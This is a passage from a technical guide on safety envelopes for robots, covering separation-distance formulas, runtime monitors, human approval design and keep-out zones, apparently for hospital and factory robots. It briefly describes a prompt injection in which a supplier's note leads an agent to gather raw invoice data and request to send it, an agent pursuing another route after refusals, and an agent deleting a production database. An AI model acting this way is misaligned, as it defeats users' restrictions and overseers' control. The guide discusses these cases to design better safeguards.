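- *Z*d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- *Z*r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Suppose the loading arm reacts within 0.1 s and stops from 1 m/s in 0.4 s, while a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. *C* is 0.2 m and the two position uncertainties add up to 0.12 m. At 0.25 m/s, the arm stops in 0.1 s:

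| Term | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| *S*h | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| *S*r | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| *S*s | ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.20 m | ½ × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125 m |
| *C* | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| *Z*d + *Z*r | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |
| *S* | 1.42 m | About 0.68 m |

More than half of the 1.42 m comes from the person's movement. Slowing the arm helps mainly because it stops sooner, leaving the person less time to approach. A longer reaction time gives the person more time to approach, and each extra 0.1 s adds 0.26 m when the arm is moving at 1 m/s.

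The approach speed of 1.6 m/s is the fixed value for walking in ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the same standard uses 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. The worker beside the loading arm reaches more often than they walk, and using 2 m/s increases the distance at full speed to 1.62 m. People can move faster than either value. If someone ran towards the arm at 3 m/s, the distance would need to be 2.12 m.

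Assuming a lower approach speed shortens the required separation distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* calculates 0.35 m for an arm moving at 0.3 m/s, but assumes that people approach at only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. At 1.6 m/s, with the other inputs unchanged, the distance is 0.53 m. The paper then measures how long the robot was closer to people than 0.35 m. This is reasonable in an experiment, but an operating envelope has to treat any time spent closer than the required distance as a violation. It should also record the assumed approach speed next to the distance.

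The intrusion distance depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives *C* = 8(*d* − 14), in millimetres, where *d* is the size of the smallest object the curtain can detect. A curtain that detects objects 39 mm wide needs 200 mm, the value in the example. A scanner near the floor may need much more, because a worker can lean across its detection plane. DGUV notes that nobody can reach over, under or around a 3D detection zone if it fits the shape and position of the hazard.

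### The formula in the current standards

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, but an envelope written today should cite ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers speed and separation monitoring in section 5.14.5 and the separation distance in the normative Annex L. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new texts and reports that the original formulas moved to this annex. Integrators can find guidance on the input values in Marvel and Norcross's *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, although it refers to the older specification.

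ISO 13855 also changed its formula in 2024. Drives and Controls, a trade publication, gives the new version as *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*, where *K* is the approach speed, *T* is the total time to stop, and *Z* is a new supplement that depends on the application. The calculation must now also include any movement of the danger point towards the person after the sensor has responded. These changes bring the general standard closer to the robot formula, which already includes the robot's movement and the position uncertainties. Where the two standards differ, ISO 10218 takes precedence because it is specific to robots.

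Conditions for a robot with a moving base need particular care. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a walking robot can approach a light curtain from the inside, so the approach speed is the sum of the robot's speed and the person's. The robot's stopping time also varies with its gait and balance. The hospital robot has no gait, but its stopping time also varies with its load and the slope of the floor.

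The inputs can also worsen as the robot ages. If the loading arm's reaction time at 1 m/s grew from 0.1 s to 0.2 s and its stopping time from 0.4 s to 0.6 s, the required distance would rise from 1.42 m to 2.10 m. An integrator who measures the inputs only once, on a new robot, cannot detect this change, so the envelope should specify when to repeat the measurements.

### From distance to permitted speed

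A robot with only one threshold would run at full speed when a person was 1.43 m away and stop at 1.41 m. It can adjust more smoothly if the controller turns the formula around and calculates the highest speed that the measured distance *d* allows. With a constant deceleration *a*, the stopping time is *v*/*a*. Substituting this into the formula for *S* and solving for *v* gives:

*v*max = √(*v*h² + (*aT*r)² + 2*a*(*d* − *C*)) − *aT*r − *v*h

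*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses an equivalent equation, in which *C* also contains the position uncertainties. For the loading arm, *C* is then 0.32 m and *a* is 2.5 m/s²:

| Distance to the nearest person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1.42 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.20 m | 0.80 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.60 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.39 m/s |
| 0.68 m | 0.25 m/s |
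| 0.48 m or less | 0 |

Even a stationary arm must not start moving when someone is within 0.48 m, because the person could come too close before the controller reacts.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a simpler rule. The robot stops inside an inner boundary and runs at normal speed beyond an outer one. Between them, its permitted speed rises linearly with distance. With boundaries at 0.48 m and 1.42 m, the rule allows the loading arm about 0.55 m/s at a distance of 1 m, slightly less than the exact formula allows. The linear rule is a safe approximation because it stays below the exact curve everywhere between these boundaries. If an integrator moved the inner boundary to 0.30 m to save time, the arm could still be moving at 0.16 m/s where the formula requires it to stop.

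### Conditions with deadlines

Some conditions concern a sequence of events, and ordinary statements about a single moment can't express them. Temporal logic adds operators for time. G means "always" and F means "eventually", which can carry a deadline. With *S* fixed at 1.42 m, a condition for the loading arm is:

G(*d* < *S* → F≤0.5 s (*v* = 0))

This means that whenever the nearest person is closer than the required distance, the arm stops within half a second. That deadline is the 0.1 s reaction time plus the 0.4 s stopping time.

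A simpler formula, G(*v* > 0 → *d* ≥ *S*), means that the arm never moves while someone is too close. A correctly working arm would violate it whenever a person crossed the boundary, because the arm can't stop instantly. A monitor based on it would report a fault at every ordinary stop.

Writing the condition formally also makes a gap easier to find. The arm could stand still for an instant, move again and stop again half a second later, and still satisfy the formula. The envelope needs another condition that requires the arm to stay still until the person has moved away.

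Software can check such formulas against a robot's data while it works, a method called runtime verification. Qin and colleagues name this theory as a basis for their monitor. A single late stop proves that the robot violated an "always" condition, but no amount of correct operation proves that it will always comply. If an "eventually" condition has no deadline, the monitor can confirm that the robot met it but never that the robot failed, so every "eventually" in an envelope needs a deadline.

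### Thresholds that flicker

If the worker stands almost exactly 1.42 m from the arm, small measurement errors can move the reading back and forth across the threshold. An arm with a single threshold would then stop and start several times a second. This wears out the brakes and makes the arm's behaviour hard for the worker to predict.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, using different thresholds for stopping and restarting. The arm could stop below 1.42 m and restart only after the person has been more than 1.60 m away for a full second. The gap between the thresholds should be larger than the normal variation in the readings. The integrator has to add this gap beyond the required distance, because stopping at 1.30 m and restarting at 1.42 m would end the flicker but let the person get too close before the arm stopped.

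Averaging several readings also reduces flicker, but it delays the response. If averaging adds 0.2 s to the reaction time, the required distance at 1 m/s grows by 0.52 m. Averaging is therefore better suited to quantities that change slowly, such as the light level in a corridor.

With a gradual speed rule, the arm slows down and speeds up instead of stopping and starting, but its speed still changes with every small error in the readings. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) limits how quickly the arm may speed up again after slowing down for a person, but still lets it brake at once.

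### The admission check

A real action depends on many conditions at once. An admission check evaluates them together just before the robot starts. Based on the list in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the check for the supply-room door could be:

| Subject | Question | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Does the current delivery require this door? | The order is for another ward |
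| Configuration | Does the robot have the gripper and software that the integrator tested? | A technician has fitted a longer gripper |
| System health | Are the scanner, brakes and arm free of faults? | The scanner reports a dirty window |
| Surroundings | Is the swing of the door free, and is there enough light? | A porter is standing beside the door |
| Permissions | May this caller order the action here and now? | It is 3 a.m. and the nurse in charge has not agreed |
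| Fallback | Can the robot release the handle and back away if the door jams? | A bed is blocking the space behind the robot |

The fallback is easy to forget because the action itself doesn't use it. A bed blocking the way back causes no problem if the door opens normally, but if the door jams, the robot has no good option left, and detecting the blocked path at that point is too late.

The robot should also check slow-changing facts first, such as the order and the gripper, and check the surroundings last, after any wait for the nurse's answer.

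Qin and colleagues' two checks together took an average of about half a microsecond per action in simulation, so computing time is no reason to skip them. Collecting the facts takes much longer. A result from the hospital robot's camera is already 0.3 s old when it arrives.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also includes a check on whether the evidence behind a request is still valid. If the integrator tested the arm only on lever handles, the robot should refuse a door with a round knob, even if all six answers are satisfactory.

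### Environment profiles

The same action can need different conditions in different settings. Qin and colleagues handle this with environment profiles, which are sets of rules that someone selects for a whole deployment. In terms of the function *E*(*a*, *s*, *c*), a profile is part of the deployment context *c*. The last column applies their profiles to the hospital robot:

| Profile | Typical rules | Moving a drip stand with the arm |
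|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Looser force limits; no human approval | Permitted |
| Real robot | Stricter motion limits; a way to undo or recover from the action | Conditional on a free path and a secure grip |
| Shared with people | Approval for some actions; restricted zones; more sensitive interruption | Approval-required, because a patient may be attached to it |
| Testing | More detailed records | As in the setting under test, with every step recorded |

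Profiles save a lot of rewriting because the planner and skill stay the same in every setting. They also let developers try an action thousands of times in simulation before anyone has to approve its use near a patient.

The danger is that the robot may be using the wrong profile. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, the monitor looked for people nearby only in the profile for shared spaces. Across all four profiles, it detected only about 25% of the cases in which a person came too close. The researchers treat this as a calibration issue. In a hospital, though, a patient can wander into a corridor that staff have closed for a robot test, so a real robot should keep detecting people in every profile.

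The robot can switch to the profile for shared spaces by itself when it detects a person, but someone with authority should have to confirm the switch back. If the robot can't determine which profile applies, it should use the strictest one. For the loading arm, a locked gate with a safety-rated switch can establish that nobody is inside the cell.

### Speed limits and interface lists in ROSClaw

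*ROSClaw*, the March 2026 framework described earlier, combines an allowlist of interfaces the language model may use with limits on movement. The software checks that direct movement commands do not exceed a speed of 1.0 m/s or a rotation rate of 1.5 radians per second (about 86° per second). An independent emergency stop works regardless of what the model does.

The allowlist is necessary because a speed limit alone would leave other command channels open. Cardenas and colleagues report that the software blocked every command outside the policy in their tests. This result applies only to what the policy describes, and they note that collision avoidance and workspace limits need additional layers.

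Even with every channel closed, a speed limit stays the same whatever the robot's surroundings. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s complies with it in an empty corridor, in front of a patient and at the top of a staircase. The limit also does not restrict how long the robot moves, and at 0.5 m/s it covers 300 m in ten minutes.

*ROSClaw* has an optional guard that blocks forward movement when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 0.35 m. This may be enough for the small robot in the tests, but the hospital robot needs 0.7 m to stop from 1 m/s, even if the obstacle is stationary. With a threshold of 0.35 m, it could drive no faster than about 0.66 m/s. A fixed distance is valid only up to a certain speed, so the envelope should state that speed limit together with the distance.

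Telling the language model the limits may also help. When Cardenas and colleagues included the numbers in the model's instructions, the share of provocative prompts that led to a blocked command fell from 12% to 9%. In ROSA, a comparable framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it fell from 22% to 14%. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the smaller difference is only three prompts and could easily be chance. Stating the limits takes very little effort, but the software still has to enforce them.

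### Conditions that are too strict

Rules that block a robot's actions too often are also a problem, because staff will look for ways around them. To measure how much work strict separation rules can prevent, Parma and colleagues simulated an arm moving objects along a fixed path for 15,000 seconds while software replayed recorded human movements nearby. The standard rule assumed that the person kept approaching at 1.6 m/s while the arm came to a stop. Under this rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps, or about one every six minutes.

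The alternative uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close they and the arm would get while the arm stops. The arm may continue as long as this distance stays above a set minimum, so it can keep working when someone nearby is slowing down. One version of the controller completed 994 laps, about one every 15 seconds.

The comparison overstates the benefit of prediction, because this controller could also leave its path to avoid the person and the standard one could not. The arm sometimes strayed so far from its path that it might have hit other equipment in a real cell. A second version slows the arm along its path and limits how far it may deviate. This version reduced the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real robot. Both versions depend on a sensor that measures human acceleration reliably. If the measurement is wrong, the arm may continue when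 it should stop.

Changing the layout is often cheaper than adding a sensor. If the worker usually stands 1.20 m from the loading arm's path, the arm can run at only 0.80 m/s. Moving the tray and the worker 0.22 m further away allows the full 1 m/s. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes a way to find such improvements. Cameras map where people stand, and software uses the map to suggest new zones and compare their effects on cost, cycle time and floor space. Because the map shows where people usually stand, it can inform the layout but can't justify a shorter separation distance for someone who turns up elsewhere.

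To find conditions that are too strict, the deploying organisation has to record refusals and check whether they were justified. Qin and colleagues had no false refusals in their simulation, which they attribute to its clear boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions. They expect some false refusals in real deployments and recommend tracking them by skill and environment profile. If the supply-room condition blocks the robot 40 times a week, 35 of them because the sensor detects a parked linen trolley, the hospital should move the trolley rather than reduce the 0.7 m margin.

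A robot can also get stuck when the language model planning its actions keeps repeating a blocked command without changing it. This happened in 19% of the failures that Cardenas and colleagues analysed. The share was 4% for one model and 31% for another. *ROSClaw* had no automatic way out of these loops, and its developers plan to add a limit on retries. An envelope can set such a limit for each condition. For example, after the third refusal at the supply-room door, the hospital robot could move out of the way and tell the ward what is blocking it.

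## Actions that need a person's approval

Some requirements can't be checked by comparing a signal with a threshold. The hospital robot can measure whether the floor around a drip stand is clear, but not whether the patient attached to the stand agrees to be moved. For actions with such requirements, the envelope has to specify which person decides and define a valid decision precisely enough for software to recognise one.

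### Which actions need approval

Any of four criteria can put an action in the approval-required set:

| Criterion | Hospital robot | Loading arm |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is serious and irreversible | Putting a tissue sample in the waste | Loading the only casting of its kind |
| The harm depends on facts the robot can't sense | Moving a drip stand that may be attached to a patient | Restarting after a collision that may have cracked the gripper |
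| Privacy | Entering a room during an examination | Filming the worker to diagnose a fault |
| The authority belongs to a person | Carrying a controlled drug | Accepting a new type of part |

Requiring approval for every irreversible action would be too broad. A sterile dressing can't be resealed, but opening the wrong one costs only a few euros. Asking is worthwhile if *p*·*d*·*L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong requests that the approver catches, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost of asking. If 1 in 1,000 samples in the waste is there by mistake, each loss costs €5,000 and the nurse catches half of the mistakes, asking saves €2.50 per request on average, while 16 seconds of the nurse's time cost about €0.20. For a €2 dressing that is wrong 1 time in 100, asking saves only one cent, less than the nurse's time costs.

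This calculation doesn't apply when approval is required for reasons of privacy or authority. A hospital requires approval for controlled drugs because a particular person is answerable for them, and that person would still be answerable even if the robot never made a mistake.

Approval also does not protect against fast hazards. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* relies on automatic protection against collisions and loss of balance because people react too slowly. It describes people as better suited to resolving ambiguity, authorising actions and making ethical or organisational judgements, provided they have enough time.

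### What an approval has to specify

An illustrative entry for carrying morphine could be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who may approve | The nurse in charge of ward 4, identified by badge; the deputy if she has not answered after 2 minutes |
| What the approver sees | The order, the contents and seal number of the box, the route, the recipient, and anything the robot could not confirm |
| What the approval covers | One trip with box 0417 from the pharmacy to the drug cupboard on ward 4 |
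| Expiry | 15 minutes after the approval, or on delivery if that is earlier |
| No answer | After 5 minutes, the robot cancels the request and leaves the box in the pharmacy |

The robot requests approval before it picks up the box of morphine, so that it isn't left waiting in a corridor with the drug if nobody answers. If the hospital wants approval to serve as a second check, the person who ordered the delivery can't also approve it.

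An approver who sees only the next action may miss the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent whose user told it to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless. Similarly, a hospital robot might ask to take a blanket to the children's ward without showing that it collected the blanket from an isolation room an hour earlier.

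Hossain and colleagues propose four rules for the approver's screen:

- Show the original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact action from a trusted record, not from the agent's own description.
- State the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one sentence.
- Link that sentence to the evidence, and show any gaps in it.

The approval should cover only what the approver saw. If the robot later changes the box, the destination or the route, it has to request approval again.

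A refusal, like an approval, needs a defined scope. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several permission requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the intended boundary. If a nurse refuses to let the hospital robot into the supply room by the front door, the nurse should specify whether the refusal covers only that door or the whole room, because otherwise the robot may try the back door.

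An approval should expire before the facts it was based on are likely to change. For example, a nurse may let the robot move a drip stand after seeing that nobody is attached to it. That approval should last about a minute, because a patient could soon be using the stand.

An unanswered request should never count as approval. In the architecture by Qin and colleagues, a request escalated to a person doesn't reach the robot's motors, so leaving it unanswered has the same effect as refusing it. Their interface also explains why a person needs to decide and records the decision. Their design has five modes of human authority: approval before the start, approval only for high-risk situations, interruption, direct takeover and review afterwards.

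### Permission and information

A robot may ask a person for authorisation or for clarification. When it asks "May I take this box of morphine to ward 4?", it is requesting authorisation, which only someone with the necessary authority can give. Anyone who knows the answer can respond to a request for clarification, such as "Do you mean the blue box or the white one?"

A clarification changes the robot's information about the action *a* or the state *s* in the function *E*(*a*, *s*, *c*), so the software then has to classify the action again. If the nurse meant the white box and it contains morphine, the robot still needs approval to carry it.

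A person's wrong answer to a robot's factual question can have the same effect as an approval. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the robotaxi passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, though no crash occurred.

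The agent's answer to a question about the scene released the vehicle. An envelope should therefore identify every clarification that can release a hazardous action and give it the same safeguards as an approval. If the robot's sensors contradict the answer, the software should apply the stricter classification.

### KnowNo and the decision to ask

A robot that never asks for clarification will often guess wrong, but asking about every instruction would make it of little use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a bounded error rate.

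A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores the five options as answers to a multiple-choice question. The options whose scores reach a threshold form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

Suppose a nurse tells the hospital robot to "bring a box of gloves", and the threshold is 0.25:

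| Option | Score | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the medium gloves | 0.62 | Yes |
| Bring the large gloves | 0.30 | Yes |
| Bring the box of masks | 0.08 | No |

The other two options score almost zero. Medium and large gloves both remain in the set, so the robot asks the nurse which size to bring. With scores of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it would have brought the medium gloves without asking. If all five options scored 0.20, the set would be empty and the robot would also ask.

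The threshold comes from examples for which people have labelled the correct option:

1. The developers collect *N* scenarios and choose an acceptable error rate *ε*.
2. For each scenario, they calculate *κ* = 1 − (score of the correct option). A high value means that the model gave the correct option a low score.
3. They sort the values from lowest to highest and take number ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉, which they call *q̂*.
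4. The threshold is 1 − *q̂*.

With 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, *q̂* is the 341st value. If it equals 0.75, the threshold is 0.25. The correct option reached that threshold in at least 341 of the 400 examples, so it should also do so in about 85% of new cases. Formally, if *y* is the correct option and *C* is the prediction set:

P(*y* ∈ *C*) ≥ 1 − *ε*

This probability is an average over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues adjust the error rate used in the calculation so that a particular set of 400 examples gives the promised result with 99% confidence.

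The guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, the method still reached its target by asking for help more often, in 86% of cases compared with 67% for a better model.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples. It extends to completed tasks only if people also answer correctly, the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. Without help, it completed the task in 51%.

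The guarantee is also too coarse for an envelope. It counts bringing the wrong gloves and bringing the wrong syringe as equal errors. It also doesn't distinguish a wrong action from a safe halt, when the robot asks for help but offers no correct option. An error rate of 15% may be tolerable for gloves, but not for drugs. Lowering the error rate makes the robot ask more often. Even with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food asked for help in 92% of trials.

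Later work addresses some of these problems. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, so the robot needs less help. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, warn that conformal guarantees "collapse" when the surroundings differ from those in the examples. They test a more robust version in simulation for planning movements among pedestrians. *INSIGHT* (2025) compares conformal methods with a learned predictor of when a robot needs help. Its tests include moved and unfamiliar objects, for which the conformal guarantee no longer formally holds. A hospital that extends the robot's work from an adult ward to a children's ward should therefore collect new examples.

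Even a perfect method for inferring what the nurse wants would not establish that the robot is permitted to do it. If the method gives "bring the morphine" a score of 0.99, the robot still needs authorisation to carry the morphine.

### Enabling devices and lockout

Factories have long used physical devices to give and withhold permission. A worker who programs a robot from inside the fence holds a three-position enabling device. OSHA explains that the robot can move only while the worker holds the device in the centre position. The robot stops if the worker releases the device or squeezes it fully, because a frightened person may do either. The 250 mm/s speed limit for teaching also applies, so the worker has time to get out of the way.

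An enabling device meets most of the requirements for a good approval. The approver can see the robot, the permission covers only the current movement, and it expires as soon as the hand moves. OSHA describes an accident in which a robot moved unexpectedly and struck a worker during programming, possibly because the worker had no enabling device.

Lockout lets workers withhold approval for a robot to be powered on. Before maintenance, they disconnect the robot from its power sources and secure the switch with a lock, usually one that only the worker at risk has the key to. OSHA refers employers to the US regulation on hazardous energy, 29 CFR 1910.147. OSHA also describes a case in which proper lockout would have kept the power off. Someone accidentally tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand.

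The hospital could use a lock for repairs and an enabling device for manoeuvring the robot by hand around a bed. But an enabling device requires one person's full attention for each robot, so it is impractical for routine deliveries.

### How much approvers can handle

If a hospital operates 40 robots and each asks for approval six times an hour, that makes 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds.

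In a study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds when people saw only a short description of the action, and 33.2 seconds when they also saw its consequences and the evidence. At 240 requests an hour, the faster decisions would take up 109% of one person's time and the slower ones 221%. Three people doing nothing else could handle the slower decisions, but in a standard queueing model with random arrivals, more than half of the requests would still wait.

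Averages can also understate an approver's peak workload. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning manipulation tasks would occupy a shared operator 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. It notes that these figures do not give an upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If a lift failure made all 40 hospital robots request approval at once, a single approver taking 33.2 seconds per request would need about 22 minutes to answer them all.

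Waymo had a similar problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Its cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that at least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

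Waiting for approval is not always safe, so the envelope should specify where the robot waits. The hospital should also plan for the number of approval requests in the busiest minute, as well as the hourly average.

### Whether people notice bad requests

Hossain and colleagues also measured how often approval prevented mistakes. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each person judged six legitimate requests and six that violated the user's instructions:

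| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information was clearly associated with fewer approvals of bad requests. It is less certain that reorganising the same facts helps, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests.

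Approval would probably work less well in a hospital, where bad requests are much rarer than in the study. If 1 in 100 requests were bad, approvers would receive about 2.4 bad requests an hour. At the rates in the study, approvers who saw a short description would approve 1.3 of these and refuse about 20 legitimate requests an hour. With the best screen, they would approve 0.6 bad requests and refuse about 34 legitimate ones. They might also stop reading carefully after hundreds of harmless requests.

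Some evidence of this comes from software agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source systems ask users to approve actions during a task, and that one programming task can trigger dozens of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions without being asked, and in 31 the approval request didn't explain the effect. These figures don't show how often approval fails, because the reports exclude cases in which it prevented an incident. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue, so a hospital shouldn't treat them as evidence that staff trust the robot.

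Evidence from remote supervision is somewhat more encouraging. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) studied remote operators helping automated vehicles at road works. The operators could handle several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. But they were alert and rested, unlike many nurses at the end of a night shift. *Attune* (2026) notes that a poorly designed interface can increase operators' workload and misdirect their attention.

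### Reducing the number of requests

Batching combines several requests into one. If a nurse approves a round of six deliveries as a single list, the 40 robots send 40 requests an hour, or one every 90 seconds. But a list takes longer to read than a single request, and a mistake in it is easier to miss. The last delivery may start long after the approval, so each entry needs its own expiry time and conditions.

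A narrower rule removes the less important requests. If the hospital requires approval only for controlled drugs instead of all medicines, and these make up one request in six, the load also falls to 40 requests an hour. But the robot could then carry a mislabelled box of morphine without anyone's approval. Waymo also chose to rely less on people. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company planned an update that would let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Before removing an approval requirement, the hospital should have checked results showing that the robot performs the action reliably.

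A standing approval covers repeated actions for a limited time, for example "until 19:00, the robots may take listed supplies from the ward 4 store". It saves the most work but can easily become too broad. Wang and colleagues describe how "always allow" choices keep widening what an agent may do, with no systematic way to narrow it again. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a production database, which they attribute to overly broad access. A standing approval should therefore have an end time, a maximum number of uses and a named person who renews it.

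The hospital also has to check whether its approvers still notice mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how quickly people approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. It also recommends planting incorrect requests that software blocks before they can take effect. For example, the hospital could send 50 requests with a wrong seal number over a month. If nurses approved 20 of them, they would be missing 40% of these mistakes. If they approved nearly all 50, each within two seconds, the action would in practice be permitted, even though the envelope lists it as approval-required. The hospital would then need another safeguard, such as a scanner that compares the seal number with the order.

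## Prohibited actions and robots that take instructions in ordinary language

A tired nurse may approve almost any request, so an envelope puts the most harmful actions beyond the reach of every approver. But writing "prohibited" next to an action doesn't stop a robot from carrying it out. Something has to enforce the prohibition, and how reliable it is depends on what that is:

| Enforcement | Hospital robot | Loading arm | What can defeat it |
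|---|---|---|---|
| Physical impossibility | It has no blade | A steel stop keeps the arm out of the aisle | An object that the robot picks up, drops or throws |
| Geometric rule | Stay out of the operating theatres | Keep the gripper away from the worker's bench | A wrong position, map or margin |
| Rule about meaning | Do not put flammable things on a stove | Do not load a cracked blank | An object or situation that the robot misidentifies |

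A robot without a blade can't cut anyone with its own tool, even if its software fails or an attacker takes control of it. No other kind of prohibition gives such a strong guarantee, but it covers only the robot's own mechanism. The hospital robot could still pick up a scalpel. A steel stop can keep the loading arm out of the aisle, but it won't stop a blank that slips from the gripper. If the arm loses a blank 1 m above the floor while moving at 2 m/s, the blank travels about 0.9 m horizontally before it lands. Hardware limits also apply without exception, so a gripper too small for medicine bottles can't fetch one for a nurse.

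A geometric rule defines a region that a point on the robot must not enter. With some surgical robots, the surgeon marks tissue on a scan, and software blocks or resists any movement of the instrument into the marked region. Like a geofence, this depends on a correct position and map. If the patient shifts by 5 mm after staff have aligned the scan with the patient's body, the protected region is off by 5 mm.

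A rule about meaning can apply to unmapped kitchens and unlisted objects. To follow the rule about the stove, the robot has to identify the object, know that it is flammable and recognise the stove. If it gets these right 98%, 97% and 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 94% of the time. Nobody can work out this figure from the rule's wording, so it has to be measured for each model and environment.

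The best enforcement is therefore the strongest that still lets the robot do its job. If the hospital robot never has to cook, a keep-out zone around the stove can replace the rule about flammable things. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists a system, CORE, that makes a similar conversion automatically by deriving safety regions from images and filtering the controller's commands accordingly. If the vision system misses a stove, however, even a perfect filter has no region to enforce there.

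### A keep-out zone that stopped the robot

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), by the group that developed the governance layer described earlier, reports a test of a keep-out zone on simulated arms. Software checked every movement that a learned skill proposed. The zone was a square 10 cm across, which the software widened by 8 cm on each side. Whenever the monitored point on the arm was inside the widened square, the software replaced the whole action with zeros, including the gripper command on single-arm robots.

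The researchers injected unsafe commands into 50 episodes of each of six tasks, with and without the software. On the five single-arm tasks, the software reduced violations by 98% to 100%. It did so mainly by stopping the arm, because the zone lay in the middle of the workspace. Depending on the task, it discarded 75% to 100% of all actions, and the robot never completed a task.

The completion figures are weak evidence by themselves. Only one task had any successes without the software, and its rate of 2% means one episode out of 50. Four of the six tasks also used skills with random settings, which would probably have failed anyway. The share of discarded actions is more convincing. Qin and colleagues identify several mistakes that an integrator could check for:

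- The zone overlapped the space in which the arm had to work. Replaying a movement known to be good would have revealed this.
- In an earlier version, the software received a position of zero at every step instead of the arm's real position.
- A limit labelled "20 N" didn't measure force. The software calculated it from the size of the movement command.
- In the two-arm task, the software monitored only one arm, so it reduced violations by just 35%.
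- The original evaluation counted violations but not completed tasks, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

The rule also considers only where the arm is, not where it is going. An arm that drifts into the widened zone can't leave, because the software discards the command to move out as well. At the outer edges of the workspace, the same software removes only the part of a movement that points outwards. A keep-out zone can work in a similar way. If *v* is the proposed velocity and *n* is a vector of length 1 pointing towards the zone, the corrected velocity is:

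*v*′ = *v* − max(0, *v*·*n*)*n*

Suppose the gripper is moving at 0.1 m/s towards the zone and at 0.1 m/s along its edge. The correction removes the movement towards the zone and keeps the movement along the edge. If the gripper is moving away, *v*·*n* is negative and the correction changes nothing. The corrected path may lead somewhere that wasn't in the plan, so the planner has to receive the change.

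The margin also has to cover the stopping distance. The loading arm reacts in 0.1 s and decelerates at 2.5 m/s², so an 8 cm margin is enough only up to about 0.43 m/s.

### When a zero command is unsafe

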